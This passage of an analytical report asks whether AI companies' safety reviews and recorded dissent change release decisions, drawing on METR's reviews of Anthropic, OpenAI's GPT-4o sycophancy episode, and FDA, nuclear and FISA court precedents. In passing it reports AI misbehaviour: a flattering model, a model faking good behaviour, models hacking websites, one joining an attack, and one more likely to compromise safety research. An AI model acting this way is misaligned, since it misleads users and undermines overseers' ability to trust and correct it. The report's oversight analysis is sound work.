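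A company doesn't have to agree with its critics, and a good answer to a hard objection can be better evidence that the review shaped the decision than a change made in response. Changes to the decision should count for more than changes to the document, because delaying a launch can be very expensive and correcting a sentence takes almost no effort.

### Who may object, and who has to listen

Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. Under its current policy, colleagues' criticism of a draft risk report goes to the executives who approve the report, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the criticism or answer it in writing, so outsiders might see no dissent even if the procedure worked perfectly.

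Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. The anonymous channel is less useful to a tester who thinks the company has underestimated a risk, because misjudging a risk doesn't necessarily breach the policy.

The policy gives outside reviewers stronger rights. In a full external review, Anthropic asks them to explain where they disagree, and they can publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic, except confidential information. But Anthropic has not had to commission a full review, because it has not declared the AI research threshold crossed. The trust can also request an external review, but according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, it didn't for the August report. Even a full review would normally come late. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and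 the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

The Safety Advisory Group is the natural place to raise an objection at OpenAI. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to explain publicly why it released a model, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation or the views of outvoted members.

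Google DeepMind is even vaguer, and its framework names nobody whose job is to object to a release. Google's model cards mention tests by people outside the team that built the model, who could well have independent opinions. But the cards report only their test results, not whether they thought the model was ready.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two results bear on whether anyone has the job of challenging management. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%, and the other eight were presumably at or near zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

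These scores cover what companies promised in writing in 2025, so a company with a thin framework would score badly even if its staff argued fiercely in private. A high score can also mislead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs the policy and approves the risk reports together with the chief executive, so the officer is poorly suited to challenge the policy or the reports.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously. Developers must pass these reports to their directors and officers at least quarterly, but the public doesn't see them.

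### What METR's reviews changed

Most of the public evidence about dissent comes from Anthropic, because it has let critics publish. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic released two critiques alongside it, one by two of its own employees and the other METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without the redactions.

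In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic described the internal critics as a separate team with access to all the same information. They disputed some of the framing, and METR disputed some details, but both accepted the conclusion. Anthropic finished its main draft on August 20 and then edited it in response to the reviews (Anthropic, 2025). The objections therefore affected the document but could not have affected the release of Claude Opus 4, which customers had been using since May.

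The next spring, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. METR explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed, so readers could see which objections from the first review were absent from the second.

#### A survey of sixteen employees

METR did the same in May 2026 for part of Anthropic's February risk report, and this time it was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that there was therefore very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative.

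METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a flaw in the survey's crucial question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming, Anthropic would have received a unanimous "unlikely".

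Five of the 16 participants at first gave different answers from the rest. Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages, and afterwards wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR wrote in the original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

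The original review contained nine objections. METR also wrote an updated version that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make:

| METR's objection | Severity | In the updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Dropped, because METR expected a correction |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements | Minor | Dropped, because METR expected a correction |
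| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Kept |
| Employees are often poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic didn't argue for its assumption that AI research is an early proxy for other dangerous research | Significant | Kept |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Kept |
| Following up with employees could push them towards reassuring answers | Minor | Kept |
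| The survey's title and wording hinted at the answer the company expected | Minor | Kept |
| Sixteen responses is a small number | Minor | Kept |

The two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make would make the report more accurate without altering its argument. They count as effective dissent, but only about wording. The other seven objections were recorded, and METR didn't expect Anthropic to resolve them in that report. By August, Anthropic was also reporting scores on a test of how well its models could substitute for its researchers, which sounds like better evidence than the survey. METR's criticism may have encouraged that, or Anthropic may have planned it anyway.

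METR judged the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable, but the months of public use came after the release, so nobody could have relied on them in February, even though they could show by May that the decision had turned out fine.

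#### Less access in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

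The limited access matters because METR had learned of the missing survey answer through correspondence, when Anthropic disclosed it after METR asked about the survey. Reviewers who see only the finished text can find a gap in the argument, but they will rarely discover that an answer reported as "no" was actually left blank. In November, when METR had much fuller access, it disputed whether the models were still below the AI research threshold.

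Anthropic had the right to veto publication in both May and October, but it didn't use that right and redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto limits what readers can infer, because they would see only the reviews the company was willing to have published. This was less of a problem in May because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

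In the pilot and in its May, October and November reviews, METR disputed parts of Anthropic's argument but accepted the overall conclusion. Honest reviewers would do this if the models were low-risk, but it is also the result a company would most like to publish, because the criticism makes the approval more believable. Outsiders will learn more the first time METR thinks a risk is high.

### A critic that the company appointed

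Anthropic's August risk report also contains about two pages of criticism by Claude, the company's AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of Claude's conflict of interest.

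According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude raised the concern that a company which knows how it will test a model may end up training the model to do well on those tests. Claude pointed to a passage about Anthropic's repeated use of training data in which a model fakes good behaviour.

Claude Mythos 5 had an advantage over METR's October reviewers because it could compare the draft with internal records. But it was also one of the models under assessment. If it were secretly working against Anthropic, it could praise the report to avoid suspicion, so its reassurance is very weak evidence. Its criticisms are more useful because people can check them against the same records.

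Anthropic also asked for this criticism, and requested dissent seems to work less well than sincere dissent. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent decades studying what happens when a minority disagrees with a group. In a 1987 experiment, she and Julianne Kwan showed people strings of letters and asked them to name the first word they noticed, which was usually one that read forwards. They then told some people that most of the others had seen a word that read backwards, and told some that only one person had. Those who thought they were in the minority copied the backward method in later puzzles. Those who had heard about a lone dissenter tried reading forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words. The dissenter helped by making people look harder, even though the backward method was no better.

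Companies often appoint a devil's advocate to get the benefits of disagreement. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had a member who sincerely disagreed. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate believed the position they were assigned to argue. This suggests that people take an argument less seriously once they know someone was assigned to make it.

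These were short experiments with strangers, and an AI company can appoint internal critics who also believe their objections. Anthropic's internal reviewers of the pilot report, for example, had the job of finding fault but may have believed all their criticisms. A critic who keeps objecting after hearing the company's answer is probably sincere.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of overruling its testers. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

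In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that a model update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had liked it, but that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. None of them had specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

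At launch, an outsider would have found no dissent, although people inside had objected and the decision-makers had considered their objections. The case also shows the risk of being too strict about vague objections. The best warning OpenAI had was "It feels off," which is hard to restate as a claim that could be proved false.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from people's impressions and the numbers looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, let some users volunteer to try models early, and announce even small updates. If it kept the first promise, testers' objections should now stop launches more often. Its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers found problems in internal testing is consistent with that.

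Still, OpenAI published this account only after the update had become a public embarrassment. Testers may have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, and outsiders wouldn't know. A few famous cases in which dissenters were right can't show how often a company should listen to them.

### Agencies that keep dissent on file

Some government agencies routinely publish internal disagreement, or at least allow it. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against the advice of its own reviewers. Boys with this disease lose muscle because their bodies make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. The main trial had only 12 participants. In another study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks.

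Ellis Unger, who headed the office that reviewed the drug, thought the increase was far too small to help and called eteplirsen a "scientifically elegant placebo". Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought the increase was reasonably likely to help patients and decided to approve the drug. Unger appealed, a board for scientific disputes examined the case, and the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock.

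The dissenters lost, but the FDA then published the memos from all sides. Readers could compare Unger's objections with Woodcock's answers and see why Califf had refused to intervene. They could also see that Woodcock had warned colleagues that the manufacturer, Sarepta, would lack the money to continue its research if the FDA rejected the drug. A summary of the science would probably have left that out.

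The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets any employee file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, including someone from a list the employee can propose, studies the opinion and reports to a senior manager, who must issue a written decision. The employee can appeal and ask the agency to publish the file.

Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its operator showed it could withstand that shaking. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running. Most of the public first heard about the dispute when the Associated Press reported it in August 2014, a year after he filed.

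None of the three AI developers promises a written decision to an employee who merely disagrees with a safety judgement. Such a promise would be a small burden, because a company could still reject bad advice as long as an executive explained why it was bad.

#### Dissent that shrank in the public version

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies carefully recorded their disagreements about Iraq, but the public saw very little of them. The classified National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and explained why at length. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about the subject, thought they were probably for something else. Air Force intelligence also doubted that Iraq was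 building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological weapons.

The public version came out a few days later, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war. It stated that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, but readers couldn't tell that these included the government's leading enrichment experts. It also omitted the Air Force's objection and many phrases, such as "we judge", that had marked conclusions as opinions. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. The dissenters had been right about the tubes, which were for rockets.

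Recording a dissent does little good if the people deciding don't read it. Members of Congress could read the classified version, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary.

A system card is like the public version of the estimate. When a developer writes that "some testers" had concerns, an outsider should ask how many there were, what their expertise was, and whether the company has removed the strongest form of their argument. Anthropic helps by giving reviewers both the redacted and the unredacted text, so that someone independent can judge what the public is missing.

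### When dissent misleads

A lack of recorded disagreement can be a good sign, because testers and managers who talk every day will settle many objections before anyone drafts a report. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25, about a month before METR finished its review. If Anthropic had corrected the survey result that week, METR might never have mentioned it, and the published review would have looked more favourable because the criticism had worked. Publishing the original review beside the updated one solves this problem by showing what changed. Companies could do something similar by listing the tests they added at a reviewer's request.

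Employees may also leave disagreement unrecorded on legal advice. Anything they write about a dangerous model may later reach a court, and California's complaint against OpenAI already draws on internal messages. In a well-documented example from competition law, Google let many internal chats disappear after 24 hours and trained employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Amit Mehta, the judge who ruled against Google in its search monopoly case in 2024, was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid a paper trail. An AI company that follows similar advice might argue about every release and leave no record of it. Recorded dissent is therefore stronger evidence that a review mattered than the absence of recorded dissent is that the review didn't matter.

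A company can also publish criticism for show. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes roughly this accusation about Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to its work. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

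The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with what METR wrote. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested that the company had missed its own early warning. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because its reviews did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the August risk report, in which Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection but does not change its conclusion.

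The next report is often the best place to check whether a developer acted on criticism. METR recommended that Anthropic add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" to its survey, use neutral wording and ask more people. Those changes would take little effort and make an unwelcome answer easier to see. Anthropic will have published METR's criticism without using it if it again relies on a survey whose most sceptical answer is "less than 50%".

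## Do reviews ever conclude against release?

METR's criticism led Anthropic to correct a report, but nobody outside the company can identify a release that the criticism stopped. A company holding back a model because of a safety finding is much better evidence, because it proves that the review could change the decision, which the other markers only make more likely.

The number of releases a company refuses can understate or overstate the influence of its safety reviews. A company may refuse none because its models are all safe, or because it fixes them as soon as testers report problems. A company can also cancel a model that was too slow or too expensive to sell, and then give safety as the reason.

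### Six ways a review can end

Refusal is only one of the outcomes to look for, and every outcome has explanations that have nothing to do with safety:

| Outcome | What happens | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The company drops the version for good | It performed badly or cost too much to run |
| Delay | The version comes out later than planned | The product wasn't finished, or a rival had just released something better |
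| Restricted access | Only chosen customers get the model, or only they get its most dangerous abilities | The company couldn't serve everyone, or wanted publicity |
| Added safeguards | Everyone gets the model, with new filters or monitoring | A law or a large customer required them |
| Internal use only | Staff use the model and customers don't | The company never meant to sell it, or wanted to keep it from rivals |
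| Release unchanged | The model comes out as planned | The model was safe, or the developers had already fixed it |

For each outcome, an outsider should ask whether the company says a safety finding caused it, and whether the company gave anything up. A company that names the finding and its date has made a claim that a former employee or a journalist could contradict. The second question matters because a company that only wants a record of a review has little reason to give up sales or computing time for it.

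Restricting a model to internal use is the hardest outcome to grade. It protects the public from misuse by customers, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing models that the public couldn't use.

### How little twenty clean reviews prove

Suppose a company has reviewed n models and refused none of them. If every review had the same chance p of ending in refusal, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no refusals would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

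p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 20 reviews, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact answer is 13.9%. A company that refuses one model in 20 would have a 36% chance of refusing none in 20 reviews.

An outsider would need to see about 60 reviews without a refusal to bring the upper bound on the refusal rate down to 5%. At one notable model every seven weeks, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, that would take eight years. Even one refusal in 20 reviews would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 22%.

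The real uncertainty is larger, because successive models resemble each other and their reviews are not independent. Counting minor variants as separate reviews would make the bound look tighter than it is. The refusal rate also depends on both how dangerous the models were and how the company behaves. In the earlier invented example, a company that always obeyed its test held back 17% of its models. It would approve five models in a row 39% of the time, but 20 in a row only 2.4% of the time.

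Outsiders can learn more from what a company did after one bad result than from a long run of comfortable passes. xAI, for example, released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model failed the company's own limit on lying.

### Models that companies held back

The public record includes at least 14 cases in which a developer withheld, delayed or restricted a model, or added safeguards to it:

| Date | Model | Outcome | Stated reason | Cost to the company |
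|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Delay of nine months for the full version | Possible misuse, such as fake news | Little |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic's first Claude | Internal use, then release in March 2023 | Safety research came first | Possibly large, since ChatGPT came out first |
| May 2022 | Google's Imagen | Internal use only at first | Misuse, and bias in the training data | Rivals reached the public first |
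| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, 34-billion version | Delay that became a refusal | Too little time for simulated attacks | Little, since a larger version came out |
| March 2024 | OpenAI's Voice Engine | Restricted access | Imitation of real people's voices | Lost sales |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Added safeguards | A biological-weapons threshold it couldn't rule out | Running the filters |
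| May 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Delay until August 1 | More safety evaluations | About ten weeks |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Delay until August 5 | More safety tests | About three weeks |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access | Hacking ability | Two months without general sales |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Added safeguards | Dangerous abilities of the same class | Blocked or weakened answers |
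| Aug 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Delay, then restricted hacking abilities | Possible, then confirmed, Critical level | Paused training and extra computing power |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic's Model 2 | Internal use only | Exploratory version, never meant for release | None that Anthropic has described |
| By Sept 2026 | An unnamed OpenAI model | Deactivated | None reported, but it took part in the Hugging Face attack | Unknown |
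| Sept 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Refusal | Problems found in internal testing | A launch planned for October |

The list is surely incomplete, because companies rarely announce a model that they cancelled early. It also mixes very different decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it predicted that people would misuse the model, not because the model had failed a test. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt, and it did cost OpenAI little, because the company sold no product based on GPT-2 and got worldwide press coverage for holding it back. Two graduate students released a copy of the full model that August, and OpenAI released the original in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

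The delay of OpenAI's open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, is more convincing because the release could not be reversed. All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release* quotes chief executive Sam Altman: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." But as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* points out, this was the second delay in four weeks, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, that same week. Altman had attributed the first delay to an unexpected research result, so OpenAI was willing to postpone this model for reasons other than safety.

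Altman also asked for time to run tests and did not say that the model had failed any. OpenAI's staff then trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, concluded that even these fell short of the High level, and released the model. If they did that work during the delay, the company moved a date so that a review could finish, and this is good evidence that the review affected the timing of the release. The delay doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with a bad result.

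Google's Deep Think is a similar case. In May 2025 the company announced that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice, and it gave the mode to trusted testers first. But Deep Think also uses a lot of computing power, and in August Google released it only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Since then, outsiders have seen Google respond to alerts from its Gemini tests by testing further and adding safeguards, but apparently never by cancelling a release.

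Meta's clearest case is the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Meta wrote in its Llama 2 paper that it was holding this version back because it had not had time to red-team it thoroughly enough, and the version was never released. Meta later postponed a much larger model, Behemoth, but that doesn't count as a reviewer's decision against release, because the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model's performance.

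xAI has apparently never announced that it held back a model over a safety finding. It restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026, after users had made sexualised pictures of real people, but by then the tools were public and regulators in several countries had intervened.

#### What GPT-6 Astra cost OpenAI

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best documented case of a company making a finding and then incurring expense and delays because of it. OpenAI announced its August 7 finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it wrote that a significant number of workloads were still paused and the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not restart its largest training run until August 28.

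OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks unrelated to hacking. Companies don't usually advertise such drawbacks in a new product.

Some of these setbacks, including the two-week pause in training, came from the Hugging Face incident, not from any test of Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI hasn't said when it originally planned to launch Astra, so outsiders can't measure the delay.

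The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the only flagship model in the table that a company dropped shortly before a planned launch because of internal tests. However, a developer can retrain a cancelled model and release it under a new number, so that customers experience the cancellation as a delay.

### Safety or some other reason

Scarce computing power is the most serious rival to safety as an explanation for restricted access. A developer that can't serve everyone has to choose its customers, and citing danger sounds better than admitting to a shortage of chips. To tell the two apart, an outsider can look at what the company restricts. A shortage should lead to high prices, waiting lists and limits on how much anyone can use, while a safety concern should lead to limits on particular tasks or people.

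Astra fits the safety explanation well. OpenAI sold the model widely and withheld only its most advanced hacking abilities, and the monitoring it added uses computing power. Fable 5 fits too, since Anthropic sold it to the general public but blocked certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

Mythos Preview is harder to judge, because Anthropic withheld the whole model from the general public when it published the system card on April 7, 2026. It gave access to selected organisations that would use the model to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. That choice of customers suggests that safety was a reason for the restriction. The stated concern was real, since Mythos Preview was the first model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But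 a company short of chips could have chosen the same customers, and Anthropic may well have had both reasons.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's risk reports leave hacking out of their main categories of danger. So Anthropic seems to have held back its strongest model even though no written threshold required it. This reflects well on its judgement, but is also a reason not to rely on thresholds alone.

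Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. The best test is how much money the developer lost by withholding the model. Withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost nothing and brought it attention, whereas withholding Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic two months of general sales of what might have been the best model on the market.

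Legal risk doesn't have to compete with the safety explanation. If a company's lawyers read a bad test result, fear a lawsuit and delay the launch, the review shaped the decision even though the motive was legal. Computing power and publicity are rival explanations because they would have led to the same decision whatever the tests found.

### Why Anthropic kept Model 2 to itself

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, but Anthropic had no plans to release it. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gave increased concern over misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason.

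Anthropic gave a different reason in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Anyone who relied on the database would have counted a refusal that the company doesn't claim.

Mowshowitz thinks Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals. The scores Anthropic published best fit the first explanation, specialisation. On an internal test of how well models can replace its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of abilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of ordinary progress.

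Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives a commercial explanation for the disclosure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of a stronger unreleased model would show investors that the company was still ahead. Lü treats the embarrassing failures in the same report as part of this strategy, on the theory that a dangerous model must be a powerful one. That is possible, but it's hard to test because the theory would explain almost anything Anthropic chose to disclose. It would also explain only why Anthropic talked about Model 2, not why it didn't sell it.

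So Model 2 counts as internal use only, with no claimed safety finding and no known cost. A smaller decision does look like a safety measure. Before staff could use the model widely, Anthropic held a short internal review, mostly discussions among the people responsible, and first deployed the model only in places with better controls.

### Stops that a government imposed

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, under export-control rules, to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic shut both models down for every user to make sure it complied.

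The shutdown was probably the most drastic interruption of any model on the list, but it isn't evidence about Anthropic's review, because Anthropic's reviewers had already accepted the release and the government cited national security. Outsiders could ask why the review didn't anticipate the objection, but a government can have concerns that no safety test measures. Counting government stops as withheld models would also make the companies that regulators trust least look more cautious.

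### Verdicts that worsen while the release goes ahead

Reviewers can also find a higher risk than before without any visible effect on a release. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check old records.

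It also revised its February verdict that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was "very low", deciding in August that "low" would have been right. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had discovered its biological-weapons filters had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had used these platforms, for some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have exposed the problem.

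Anthropic then had one of its models read every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Lü reports that the review found no evidence of actual misuse.

Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering that an earlier assurance was wrong, which few companies would do. But the revision provides little evidence about release decisions, because the gap had closed in April, four months before the report, and the models concerned had long been on sale. Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing its development broadly.

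In 2026, Anthropic's overall risk label and its release decisions moved in opposite directions. An April risk assessment called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", yet that same month Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In August, Anthropic raised the risk label but changed nothing it had on sale. These decisions may be consistent with the labels, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over hacking and the labels covered other dangers. But outsiders can't use the labels to predict what Anthropic will do. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A worse label would be much more informative if Anthropic wrote down in advance what it would do on reaching "medium".

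Two models were released even though their system cards reported worse results than earlier models on some safety measures. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, and Simula's researchers criticised Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, noted a real decline in how easily OpenAI can monitor Astra's reasoning. A worse result can still be acceptable, so neither release proves that the reviewers were powerless.

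### The court that almost never refused

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which critics called a rubber stamp, decides in secret whether the government may spy on particular people inside the United States. The journalist Joe Kloc reported that it refused only 11 requests from its creation in 1978 until 2013. The government made roughly 34,000 requests in that time, so the court refused about one in 3,000.

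In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained to the Senate why that figure misled people. Walton (2013) described what happens before the government files anything that enters the statistics:

1. The government sends a near-final draft, usually at least seven days before it wants a ruling.
2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge.
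3. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government.
4. The government adds information, narrows its request, asks for a hearing, files the draft unchanged or gives up.

The published approval rate of over 99% counted only final applications. Requests that the government abandoned after step 3 didn't appear, and those it had rewritten counted as plain approvals.

The court had only just begun tracking these changes. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it, not counting corrected typing errors. If that quarter was typical, as Walton believed, the court changed roughly 750 requests for every one it refused.

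The figure has weaknesses, some of which Walton admitted. It covers three months when the court was under intense public criticism, and deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it "can be a judgment call". Steve Vladeck, a law professor at American University, told CIO that the data was "practically useless" without knowing what sort of changes the court was demanding. The changes shouldn't count equally, since by Walton's account they could range from an extra reporting duty to approval of only part of the surveillance.

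Congress later required annual statistics that separated changes from refusals. According to the federal courts' administrative office, the court received 1,614 applications in 2017. It modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 completely. Those 26 included proposals that the government withdrew after learning that the judge would not approve them. They were more than twice the number of refusals that the old count showed for the court's first 35 years. The government may have made bolder requests in 2017, but much of the difference probably comes from counting withdrawals.

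A court that demands many changes can still miss serious errors and omissions. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant ones in the government's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four applications. Its staff could question the government's reasoning, but they depended on the government for the facts. Reviewers who see only what an AI company's own testers report have the same problem.

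### Half of new drugs fail the first time

Drug approval is the opposite extreme. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA (2014) followed 302 applications for new kinds of drug that companies submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved 151, or half, at the first attempt. It approved another 71 after the companies tried again, typically more than a year later, which left 80 without approval.

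An AI company's first-attempt release rate isn't comparable to the FDA's first-attempt approval rate, although a company that released half its models at the first attempt would look extraordinarily careful. The FDA can refuse a drug whose maker wants to sell it, whereas an AI company reviews its own product and can fix or drop it before anyone calls the review finished. Drug companies also drop products before the FDA reviews them. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and the makers abandon most of the others before asking for approval.

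Drug rejections also show that a company's public explanation can be unreliable. When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and for many years it kept these letters confidential. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of those companies told the public.

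The drug companies had an incentive to hide safety problems. An AI company that holds back a model may instead have an incentive to exaggerate them, so outsiders need to see the reviewers' own words in either case.

### Changes that nobody counts

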